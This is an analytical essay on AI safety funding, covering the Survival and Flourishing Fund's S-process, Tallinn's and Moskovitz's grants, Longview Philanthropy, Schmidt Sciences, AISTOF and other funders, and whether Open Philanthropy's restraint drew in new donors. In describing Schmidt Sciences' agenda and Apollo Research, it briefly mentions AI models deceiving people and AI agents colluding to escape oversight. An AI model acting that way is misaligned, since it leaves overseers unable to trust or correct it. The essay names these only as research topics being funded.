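The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants through its S-process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve outside evaluators, or "recommenders", worked in three tracks. Six were on the Main Track, and the other six were split between a Freedom Track, concerned with AI and concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track, concerned with people whom AI might leave behind.

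Each recommender first draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve depends on the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves. Tallinn, as the funder, draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software then simulates what each recommender would fund with different budgets, giving each successive dollar to the applicant for whom that recommender values it most. Tallinn looks at the results and makes the final changes.

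The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* explains that the fund's method favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone agrees on. In 2025, for example, MIRI received $1.6m, almost all of it through the three Freedom Track recommenders. Only $46,000 came through the six Main Track recommenders.

An invented example shows what happens to money from other funders. Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to divide between two applicants, groups A and B. The first dollar to A is worth 10 and the first dollar to B is worth 6, and the value of another dollar to either group falls by 1 for every $100,000 that group gets. A receives the first $400,000, which brings its value down to 6, and the two groups split the rest equally. A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4.

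If the recommender learns that Open Philanthropy will give B $200,000, it values even the first dollar it gives B at only 4. It then gives A $700,000 and B $100,000, so half of Open Philanthropy's grant has in effect gone to A. This is funging in the opposite direction from the case where Open Philanthropy reduced its own grant by the $200,000 another funder gave.

The recommender in this example still spends the full $800,000. A funder who refuses to fund anything worth less than 4 would give A $600,000 and B nothing, and would keep the remaining $200,000. So whether Open Philanthropy's restraint increased Tallinn's giving depends on whether he spends a fixed budget or funds everything above a minimum value.

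Outside money can also help an applicant. Since 2025 the fund has let applicants take some of their grant as a matching pledge, under which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Applicants who agreed got a higher evaluation, because the algorithm counted the outside money that the pledge required. Such pledges made up $9.7m of the $34.3m recommended that year. To release all of it, other donors would have to give $9.7m if Tallinn matched each of their dollars with one of his, or $3.2m if he added three.

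Tallinn introduced the pledges because requests for the fund's money were getting "ridiculously contested", and he wanted applicants to raise money more widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists grants that the recommenders would have made with more money, so that other donors can fund them. Tallinn was therefore deliberately leaving room for other donors too. The higher evaluation is deserved only if the matching donors would otherwise have given to something less useful, and a donor who already supported the applicant may have just waited for the match.

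### The 2026 round

Manifund puts the fund's yearly totals at $33m in 2023, $41m in 2024 and $35m in 2025. Judging by what each recipient does, about $29m of the 2025 grants, or 86 per cent, went to AI, and about half of the rest went to biosecurity. In 2026 the total rose to $64m, nearly all from the main round.

That round opened with Tallinn as its only funder and an estimate of $14m to $28m. Moskovitz later joined as a second funder, and the round ended with recommendations of $63.13m.

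| | 2025 round | 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $10–20m | $14–28m |
| Total recommended | $34.33m | $63.13m |
| From Tallinn | $34.33m | $34.10m |
| From Moskovitz | none | $29.03m |
| Through Main Track recommenders | $14.97m | $13.49m |
| Through Freedom Track recommenders | $13.99m | $31.22m |
| Through Fairness Track recommenders | $1.80m | $8.02m |
| Through an average of all recommenders | $3.58m | $10.40m |

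Tallinn's contribution hardly changed, and Moskovitz's money accounts for the whole increase. Much of the excess over the estimate also arose because the total included two funders' money, while the estimate covered only one. Tallinn's share alone was 22 per cent above the top of the estimated range, but exceeding the estimate is normal for this fund. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round from 2019 to 2024 fell below its estimate and most exceeded it. The first round of 2023 distributed $21m against an estimate of $10m.

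The Freedom Track's total looks even stranger, at $31.22m against an estimate of $2–4m. In 2025, with Tallinn's money alone, it had already reached $13.99m against the same estimate. The track's name is misleading, because the total covers everything its recommenders supported, whatever the purpose. In 2025 applicants who said their work served freedom, alone or together with fairness, received under $12m from all the recommenders combined. The rise in 2026 therefore mostly means that the funders trusted three particular people with more money, and it is weak evidence of whether Moskovitz wanted to spend more on limiting concentrations of power.

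### Would Tallinn have given less if Open Philanthropy had given more?

Tallinn has regularly spent more than estimated, which is the best evidence that he would have given less if Open Philanthropy had funded more. He seems to decide partly on the strength of the applications, and he has exceeded the estimates when they were good. If Open Philanthropy had already funded the best ones, he might not have spent some of that extra money. But the estimates may also have been cautious, so that applicants wouldn't count on money that might not come.

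The evidence from 2026 points the other way. Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI safety commitments, and Moskovitz put a further $29m into the round Tallinn was funding, yet Tallinn gave almost exactly what he had given the year before. Applications had also improved, which may have offset some crowding out. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he found "much better funding opportunities" that year and would have liked his choices to get "vastly more money" than the round had.

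Tallinn also offered money elsewhere in 2026, including $10m for a new funding platform, at least $5m for a prize for safety inspections between AI companies, and an estimated $6–12m for three smaller rounds on other causes. If he pays all of it, he will have given at least as much in 2026 as in 2024. Most of his giving therefore seems not to have depended on what Open Philanthropy did. Its restraint may have added millions of dollars in some years, but probably doesn't account for most of the fund's roughly $216m to date.

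### Moskovitz as the second funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 announcement mentions three funders, and its 2023 results again refer to "funders" in the plural, so Manifund isn't quite right to call the 2026 main round the fund's first with more than one funder. But Moskovitz's arrival matters more here, because it affects any count of new donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly doubled its giving in 2026, but this is weak evidence that other philanthropists were stepping in, because 46 per cent of the main round came from the person whose restraint is supposed to have drawn them in.

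Moskovitz benefited from giving this way because Coefficient Giving was short of staff, and the fund's recommenders are outsiders who work part-time. They can also support a group that Coefficient Giving's staff have turned down. So Tallinn's fund, which spent seven years developing a method that Moskovitz could use without hiring anyone, may have drawn in the larger donor.

The fund's process for choosing grants was under strain. Mowshowitz and his colleagues had over 200 applications to consider, and the fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on them. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted to "confusion and uncertainty", late decisions and a backlash from some evaluators. The company declined to process some grants that the evaluators had recommended. It also ruled out work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and asked nine outside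 organisations for advice on disputed grants. In October the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because of his public statements. It is unclear whether Moskovitz's arrival contributed to any of this, but a second funder who worries about his reputation could bring to the fund the kind of restraint he had practised elsewhere.

Until 2026, grantees that limit how much of their budget comes from Good Ventures could count a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as outside money. Now nearly half of such a grant may come from the same person who funds Good Ventures.

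### Tallinn's conditional $10m

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched a platform on which any large donor can use a method similar to the S-process. His nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped to build the S-process software. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists $10m from Tallinn for the first round, on condition that other funders give $10m. It also lists about $5m from Moskovitz, at least $5m in total from two anonymous donors, and about $2m each from two existing AI safety funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

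The offer was meant to overcome a version of the giver's dilemma in which, as Lightcone Commons puts it, every nonprofit funder "wants to be last". On the platform, funders who support the same project share its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If Tallinn is giving $10m and Moskovitz $5m, and both want a project to get $300,000, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. The split doesn't depend on how wealthy each funder is, so Ben Hoffman would presumably object that Moskovitz pays too little.

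A condition like Tallinn's has the most effect near the threshold. If other donors have promised $9.9m, the next $100,000 releases $10m. Once they have passed $10m, further donations release no more money. On the figures at launch, the other funders had promised about $14m with Moskovitz and a little over $9m without him, so his money probably took them past $10m.

Little of that $14m was clearly new to AI safety. About $9m came from Moskovitz and the two existing funds, one of which, the Long-Term Future Fund, was closing and giving away its remaining money. The anonymous donors may have been newcomers, though Habryka knew little about their giving. Tallinn would probably have spent his $10m on similar work if the condition had not been met. At first, the offer mainly brought existing donors together. By November the platform expected to grant about $45m in its first round, up from about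 $24m promised at launch. The case for crowding in depends on who supplied the difference and what they would otherwise have done with the money.

The inspection prize has a similar design. Tallinn will add up to $5m to his first $5m, giving one dollar for every two that others contribute, so the prize could reach $20m.

### What Tallinn chose to fund

Open Philanthropy's restraint probably had more influence on where Tallinn gave than on how much. The S-process scores applicants by what another dollar would do for each of them, so a group that Open Philanthropy has passed over scores higher than an equally good one that Open Philanthropy has funded. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.3m for Lightcone Infrastructure, which works in an area that Good Ventures had left. It also recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, after Open Philanthropy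 had warned that conservative groups might not suit its own donors.

However, about $3m went to four organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported: MATS, FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a policy centre at RAND. Most of the money for FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI was in matching pledges, so both had to find other donors to collect the full amount.

Tallinn's own views would also have led him to different grants from Open Philanthropy's, even if its budget had been larger. His published priorities include certifying data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. He has let recommenders with very different outlooks spend his money, and Habryka mentions past grants for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

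In 2026 Tallinn also set aside money for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said these rounds were meant to reach work it had not historically supported, and were motivated by compassion towards all sentient beings. If he keeps moving money towards such causes while Coefficient Giving spends more on AI, that would suggest crowding out, but the sums so far are small and his gifts to the main round have not fallen.

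## Who recruited the donors that Longview Philanthropy advises?

Open Philanthropy paid for a good deal of the recruiting. Longview Philanthropy finds rich people and helps them give, and by November 2025 Open Philanthropy had recommended over $22m in grants to it, mostly for running costs. So we can't simply assume that Longview's donors came because Open Philanthropy held back. But Longview had existed for about four years before the first of those grants, it had other backers, and some of its recent donors were already worried about AI when they arrived.

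### What a donor adviser does

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. Its main clients give more than $1m a year and may later give far more. In an April 2025 forum post, Longview described the ideal new client as someone at the level of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

A client who knows little about AI risk starts with briefings, meetings with experts and other philanthropists, and sometimes a residential summit. Longview's staff then draw up a giving strategy, recommend grants, vet the recipients, help with the paperwork and later assess what the grants achieved. The client pays nothing for these services.

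The same post announced a lighter service for people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and "already understand the case" for it. They get an introductory call and access to Longview's best grant recommendations. Longview had already tried group sessions with finance professionals in December 2024 and with employees of a technology company in February 2025.

Donors decide whether to make the grants that Longview recommends, while Longview's staff choose the grants made from its funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes its main fund for AI safety. In its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, the fund raised $20m and gave $11.1m to 18 organisations, an average of about $600,000 each. Only people giving over $100,000 can join, and only they see the fund's full reports. Longview Philanthropy explained that this privacy lets such funds support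 riskier or confidential projects. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fund supported work that Open Philanthropy wouldn't.

Small donors have never added much to the totals. Longview's public fund took in $1.5m from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $700, and Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announced in 2026 that it was closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Head of Development Operations*, a job advert, mentions donors making "seven-, eight-, and nine-figure gifts". One nine-figure gift would exceed everything Longview moved in 2025, so the question of who recruited its donors is mostly about a few people.

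### How much money Longview moves

In its spring 2026 advert *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, Longview Philanthropy put its total at about $100m for 2018 to 2024 and over $70m for 2025. It later raised the 2025 figure to over $75m, more than double the 2024 total.

These figures cover nuclear weapons policy and other causes as well as AI. Manifund's $60m figure for AI safety in 2025 comes from a Longview staff member, who gave it as the total Longview had directed to all causes. It may still be about right for AI alone, now that the overall total has risen, but Longview hasn't published a breakdown by cause.

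It is also unclear what counts as Longview's money. In *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, from mid-2025, Longview Philanthropy claimed to have "directly influenced or moved" over $120m since its founding. That total could easily include gifts that donors would have made without its advice.

Longview aimed to move about $200m in 2026. On a hiring page quoted by Manifund, it predicted that this would make it "the second largest funder in that field". Longview has since taken the page down, and in an August advert it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The removal doesn't show that Longview gave up on the target, since hiring pages come down when jobs are filled. But second place looks doubtful even at $200m, because Manifund expects $250m in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and some of Longview's money will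 go to nuclear policy.

### Who paid for Longview

Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to Longview as of November 2025, worth $22.25m together.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, October 2024 | $15.96m |
| General support, December 2023 | $4.02m |
| AI policy project with the OECD | $0.77m |
| Free research and education about giving | $0.60m |
| Nuclear security grantmaking, April 2022 | $0.50m |
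| Two events on far-UVC light, for biosecurity | $0.23m |
| Two individual researchers and a film project | $0.18m |

Open Philanthropy knew it was paying for donor recruitment. General support makes up 90 per cent of the money. Good Ventures recorded the 2023 grants as paying for Longview's operating costs, and placed them in a programme for "growing and empowering the community" that works on global catastrophic risks. It described the larger grant as also paying for operations, at an organisation providing "education, advisory and grantmaking services to donors". Another $595,426 went towards free education on giving for what Open Philanthropy called "the public and philanthropists".

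The OECD grant paid for work with the intergovernmental organisation on policies that could reduce existential risks from AI, and had nothing to do with finding donors. The list also includes no large sum for Longview to pass on to AI safety groups. So the $75m that Longview directed in 2025 doesn't seem to have been Good Ventures' money, which distinguishes it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

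But Open Philanthropy didn't create Longview. Open Philanthropy's earliest listed grant to it, in April 2022, gave $500,000 over two years for the nuclear grantmaking of one employee, Carl Robichaud. An earlier version of *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed that grant alongside $15m from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy began giving Longview general support thirteen months later. It may have been replacing a lost backer, but the Future Fund's money had been for Longview's own grantmaking, not general support.

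Other people also pay for Longview's operations. The current profile lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert, along with unnamed philanthropists and foundations. Rockefeller also sits on the board of Longview's US charity, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*. Their contributions are not public, so any figure for Open Philanthropy's share is a guess based on Longview's likely costs. Longview had about 25 staff in spring 2026. If each cost $250,000 a year, including offices and travel, its budget was around $6m, and the October 2024 grant could have covered that for more than two and a half years. Open Philanthropy was probably the largest funder of Longview's operations by then, and quite possibly gave more than the others combined.

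Longview's growth fits this. It moved about $14m a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and over $75m in the year after the big grant. But in 2025 AI was also constantly in the news, AI investors were getting much richer, and Longview had been working more with donors who already accepted that the risks were real. Some of these donors would have given without Longview, perhaps later or to weaker projects.

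Even so, the grant could have been a bargain. Suppose it lasted three years and Longview moved $75m a year, or $225m in all. If the donors would otherwise have spent their money on something worthless, the grant had to bring in only $16m of new money, 7 per cent of the total, to match what Open Philanthropy could have done by giving the $16m directly to similar projects. If the donors' other choices would have been 80 per cent as good, the figure rises to $80m, or 36 per cent. Longview's original clients, rich people still deciding what to support, probably have other plans that are worth less by Open Philanthropy's standards. Donors who already understand the case for AI safety are more likely to have other choices that are nearly as good.

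### Coefficient Giving's own advisers

Open Philanthropy also advised donors itself. By October 2025 its partnerships team was working with over 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and was looking for more who would give at least $250,000 a year. The team offered to assemble a set of grants for each donor quarterly or yearly.

Donors who preferred not to choose their own grants could be introduced to Longview's funds or to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started in 2023. Open Philanthropy described both as independent of it and said it was glad of their independence. If a donor took Open Philanthropy's advice and gave to Longview's Frontier AI Fund, both organisations might include the gift in their totals, so adding the totals could count some gifts twice.

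Open Philanthropy offered to tell these donors about its occasional one-to-one matches too. It does restrain its own giving in a match, but the donor learns about the match because an adviser calls. Open Philanthropy hasn't published how much outside money the matches brought in.

Advising other donors has since become a much larger part of Coefficient Giving's plans. In a 2026 advert for someone to run this work, it reported directing over $250m from other donors in 2025, compared with over $900m from Good Ventures, and said it aimed eventually to direct more than $1bn a year from others. It expected AI safety and biosecurity to be "a key part" of the job. On 30 October 2026 it announced that Joe Huston would lead the practice and oversee its expansion. The $250m covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare, so it doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving's advised donors give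 more to AI safety than Longview's do.

By then, a shortage of willing donors may no longer have been the main problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists waiting for advisers who can find them something to fund. Because the post was written to attract applicants, it may overstate the shortage of staff. But if it is broadly right, many of the newest donors arrived without much recruiting, and advisers now mainly affect how quickly and how well they give.

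### What the donors have said

The best evidence would be donors explaining why they started, but there is very little of it. Longview Philanthropy's website carries praise from a journalist, a former US defence official and the philosopher Toby Ord, none of whom is speaking as a donor. The closest is Stacey Kline, chief executive of Otto Intelligence, who describes "intensive learning on massive challenges". That sounds as if she has been through the programme, but she doesn't mention AI, Open Philanthropy or any group that lacked money. The named funders of Longview's operations don't explain their reasons on the site either.

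Longview reports that it introduced three of its donors to the Giving Pledge and that all three signed. This is some evidence that Longview can change how much people promise to give. But it doesn't show what those donors would have funded otherwise, and the pledge doesn't require anyone to give to AI safety.

Rich donors to a politically contested cause may not want their names known, which explains part of the silence. But anyone who claims that these donors came because of Open Philanthropy's restraint is relying on what advisers told them and doesn't know what persuaded the donors.

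### Gaps in the pitch

In its April 2025 post, Longview offered donors three kinds of project: those that "the largest donors are unlikely to fully fund"; those that need or can only accept a certain kind of donor, such as one from a particular country; and those that would benefit from more donors. Open Philanthropy made a similar case in an appeal six months later.

Only the first kind of argument clearly depends on the largest funder holding back. The third might even become more common if Good Ventures gave more, because a group that gets 90 per cent of its income from one foundation has more reason to look for other donors than one that gets 40 per cent. If Open Philanthropy had paid for everything it thought worthwhile, Longview would have lost one of its three arguments and perhaps gained a stronger version of another.

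The pitch also depended on things that Open Philanthropy had paid for. Longview's AI grantmaking team had two members in April 2025. One of them, Aidan O'Gara, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Epoch AI, both of which Open Philanthropy supported. Many of the organisations that an adviser could show a new donor had relied on Open Philanthropy's grants as they grew. Without those grants, Longview would have found other staff and projects, but in a field this small it would have had fewer to choose from.

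Restraint may still have mattered indirectly. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Longview in October 2024, the year in which Good Ventures neared its intended rate of spending. A funder that expects its own budget to stop growing has a good reason to pay someone to find other donors. If that was the reasoning, the limit on Good Ventures' money helped bring in new donors by giving Open Philanthropy a motive to recruit them, whether or not those donors noticed that anything was going unfunded. But neither organisation has given this as the reason for the grant, and Open Philanthropy had already begun giving Longview general support in 2023.

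Without the grants, Longview would probably have had fewer staff and reached fewer people, however much work Good Ventures left for others to fund. Even if Good Ventures had not held back, Longview could have used the grants to teach newcomers about AI risk and offer them projects that needed other funders. For donors who needed persuading, the recruiting probably mattered more than how much Good Ventures left unfunded.

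## Why did Schmidt Sciences and other independent funders enter the field?

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of the few newer funders to have published its reasons for supporting AI safety research. It wrote that the field was short of money, university researchers were short of resources, and AI was advancing quickly. It did not mention Open Philanthropy. The best evidence that a newer funder filled a gap left by Open Philanthropy comes from Open Philanthropy itself and concerns a less well-known funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

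### Schmidt Sciences' first $10m

Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects in its AI safety program in February 2025 (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*). All were about testing and evaluating large language models, and they received about $370,000 each on average. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of such warnings. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power, and OpenAI provided access to its models.

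Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, called the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". The foundation now puts more weight on who does the research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes academics as "underleveraged" and argues that companies have little commercial reason to fund basic safety science, because its benefits are spread widely and may take years to arrive.

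More money from Open Philanthropy would have weakened some of these reasons. A large programme of university grants could have paid for the computing power professors lacked, and it would have eased the field's shortage of funding. But it would not have changed companies' incentives or slowed AI down.

Schmidt was also giving to the field before 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a research fund of over $10m in October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn among the backers, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences dates from 2024, so the original gift presumably came from Schmidt himself or one of his earlier organisations. Either way, his interest seems to predate Open Philanthropy's slow spending in 2024.

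### Work that Schmidt Sciences would not fund

The programme's first research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), excluded research into catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. The foundation also declined to fund new methods of making models safer. It wanted better tests, including tests for inaccuracy, hate speech and breaches of privacy, problems it saw as barriers to using language models in education and healthcare.

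Catastrophic risk was Open Philanthropy's main reason for funding AI safety, so its interests overlapped only partly with those of Schmidt Sciences. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund from about late 2024, argued that Open Philanthropy funded little technical safety work compared with the rest of its catastrophic-risk portfolio. It also argued that Schmidt's new programme would not fill the gap because it excluded catastrophic risks. The fund was competing for the same donors, but Berger's account of 2024 and Schmidt Sciences' own agenda support both points.

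One passage in the agenda does suggest that other funders' plans affected what Schmidt Sciences funded. The foundation declined to fund conventional formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) partly because the British research agency ARIA planned to fund it. Schmidt Sciences might also have avoided academic safety research if Open Philanthropy had announced a big programme there. But it also turned down formal verification because it doubted that the method would work on the largest models.

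Schmidt Sciences has also funded research alongside others. In 2025 it joined the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI lists ARIA among the project's original backers, and the fund has since grown from over £15m to £27m.

### The move towards misalignment

Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), a call for proposals issued in March, offered up to $500,000 per project for research on "reasoning models", which do more computation before answering. It excluded catastrophic-risk research unless it concerned that extra computation. The foundation chose about 20 projects, so the round probably cost no more than about $10m. Most of the money seems to have been awarded in early 2026.

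Three more calls followed that year:

| Subject | Deadline | Grants offered |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 17 May 2026 | up to $1m, or $1m to $5m |
| Interpretability | 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1m |
| Multi-agent safety | 8 August 2026 | up to $1m |

The call on trustworthy AI was the most ambitious, with up to $5m available for a single project. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that could detect and correct deception. It called this effort a pilot and said good results might lead to a much larger investment. Here, at least, the foundation was holding money back until it had evidence that the research worked, not because the field had no room for more.

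Schmidt Sciences was one of several funders of work on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a combined total of up to $10m from Schmidt Sciences and partners including ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org.

By 2026 the foundation's interests had moved much closer to Open Philanthropy's. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) focuses on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Its questions include how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves and whether AI agents might collude to escape oversight.

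The changing evidence about AI probably prompted this funding. The agenda cites deception and other misaligned behaviour in models already in use. A search for neglected work is a weaker explanation, because Open Philanthropy had more than tripled its technical safety spending in 2025.

Research that Open Philanthropy had paid for probably helped too. The agenda's questions about controlling untrustworthy models refer to work by Redwood Research, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The programme's advisers include Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist whose cybersecurity benchmark Open Philanthropy supported, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy for years. This made it easier for Schmidt to find serious research to fund, but it doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy brought him into the field.

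### A small part of Schmidt's money

Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give about $20m to AI safety in 2026. The estimate is rough because the foundation had not named the winners of any of its three calls by 1 November. Belinsky left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not publicly named a successor.

Eric Schmidt's fortune is tens of billions of dollars. Even if it were only $20bn, $20m would be 0.1% of it, and he could have used 0.25% to match the total of about $50m that Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024.

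AI safety is not the main part of the foundation's AI work either. In December 2024 Schmidt Sciences awarded up to $12m over two years to 25 scholars through AI2050, a fellowship for research that would help AI benefit humanity by 2050. That round was larger than the first round of safety grants. Manifund describes most of the foundation's other AI funding as aimed at beneficial uses or faster progress, and estimates that about two of its 11 AI staff work on safety.

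The amount of work that Open Philanthropy left unfunded probably had little influence on how much Schmidt gave. If he had simply wanted to fill the gap, he could have given several times as much. More plausible limits are his foundation's preference for academic research, its small staff and its other interests, which range from astrophysics to climate.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

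JueYan Zhang's fund is a better test because it paid for technical safety work while Open Philanthropy was slow to do so. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* dates the fund to September 2023. Zhang had spent a decade "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income), and he sits on the boards of two global health charities.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from donors, whom a draft profile by Manifold Markets (2025) describes as people who give between $100,000 and $10m a year. According to the fund's own summary in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, it has raised more than $30m and committed to more than 150 grants. Yearly figures are much less certain. Manifund's bulletin gives about $15m for 2025 and $40m for 2026, but the estimate in Manifund's grants database is only $25m for 2026, and the database has details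 for just 9 per cent of the fund's giving.

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that it had been slow on technical safety and was glad that Zhang's fund had been "doing some independent funding in that space before we scaled up".

This statement is unusually direct evidence. Open Philanthropy wanted to support this work and had the money but was slow to spend it, and another funder paid for some of the work in the meantime. The statement appeared in an appeal for new donors, so Open Philanthropy had a reason to praise another fund, but it had no obvious reason to invent a failing of its own.

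This doesn't show that Zhang started the fund because of that failing. Berger was describing slow spending in 2024, and the fund opened in September 2023. Open Philanthropy may have been slow in 2023 as well, but Zhang does not seem to have explained publicly why he started the fund. There were other reasons to start one that year. ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue, and the collapse of FTX ten months earlier had ended the Future Fund, so part of the funding gap Zhang found had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy.

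The fund's description emphasises catching new opportunities quickly, in governance and audits of AI systems as well as technical research, so its purpose was wider than filling the technical gap. But the need for speed can come from a large funder's slowness. According to the appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, other funders could take 6 to 24 months to get going in a new area. A fast fund is useful in those months even if the largest funder eventually pays for everything. Zhang could have founded his fund for that reason without thinking that Open Philanthropy's total budget was too small.

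The fund was probably set up for other reasons and noticed the technical gap later. Open Philanthropy's slowness still made the fund's grants more valuable, because a grant from Zhang in 2024 could determine whether a project happened that year.

The fund also kept growing after Open Philanthropy caught up. Its donors may have seen plenty of other work to fund, or valued Zhang's judgement and speed. Open Philanthropy may itself have introduced some of them.

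Zhang also influences grants beyond his own fund, so new money in AI safety does not always bring new people to decide where it goes. He advises Schmidt Sciences' safety programme and is one of about 40 people who can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

### Macroscopic, Astralis and Jan Beckers

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded in 2019. It was first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. It focuses on preventing the misuse of AI, on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. It isn't seeking donations, and it makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest. Manifund doesn't say who provided its initial funding.

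Macroscopic was founded before Open Philanthropy's slow year and before Good Ventures withdrew from several areas of work in 2024, so those events can't explain why it exists, though they may have affected which groups it supported later. Its stated interests also suggest that it has its own view of what could go wrong with AI, which it would presumably have held however much Open Philanthropy gave.

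The Astralis Foundation fits the case for independent funders more closely. This British nonprofit, with a sister foundation in Sweden, has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It looks for neglected work, especially on AI safety in Asia, including China, and on AI governance in Europe. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised and spent more than $30m in its first 18 months.

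Open Philanthropy had argued that European policy groups benefit from recognisably European funders, a need Good Ventures could not meet by giving more. If Astralis's donors joined for the sake of independence, they were responding to how much of the field relied on one funder.

Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, acted on this argument in September 2026, when he committed €50m of his own money to a new AI safety fund over three to seven years, or about €7m to €17m a year. His sister Lisa Beckers, who manages the foundation behind the fund, called for more people in the field and "more independent capital to support them". The siblings set up the foundation in 2023, and its earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The €50m was therefore an expansion by existing donors, and it came while Coefficient Giving was also expanding rapidly.

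| Funder | Began | Giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | safety programme announced 2025 | $10m | about $20m |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | 2023 | about $15m | $25m to $40m |
| Macroscopic | 2019 | about $30m | up to $100m, including other causes |
| Astralis | about 2024 | no yearly total | about $100m |
| Beckers's foundation | 2023 | no yearly total | about $10m |

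The 2026 figures mix outside estimates with plans, which funders may not carry out. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20m a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this money seems never to have materialised, and the foundation's website no longer mentions it. Looking only at funders who arrived therefore overstates how well unfilled gaps attract donors.

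### FAR.AI's funders in 2025

Newcomers have often supported the same groups as Open Philanthropy, rather than groups it had not funded. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, secured over $30m in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

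These sources overlap. Open Philanthropy had supported the Georgetown centre, and Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both backed the Forum's fund. Three of the five could therefore have contributed to FAR.AI twice, once directly and once through another supporter.

FAR.AI did not publish how much each funder gave, but most of the $30m probably came from Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3m that year for FAR.AI and three other groups combined. Schmidt Sciences' first 27 safety grants totaled about $10m, and the Forum's fund has had little more than that for all its grantees since 2023. If Coefficient Giving did supply most of the $30m, FAR.AI was not limiting it to a minority share, and the other funders gave even though Coefficient Giving was already paying for a great deal.

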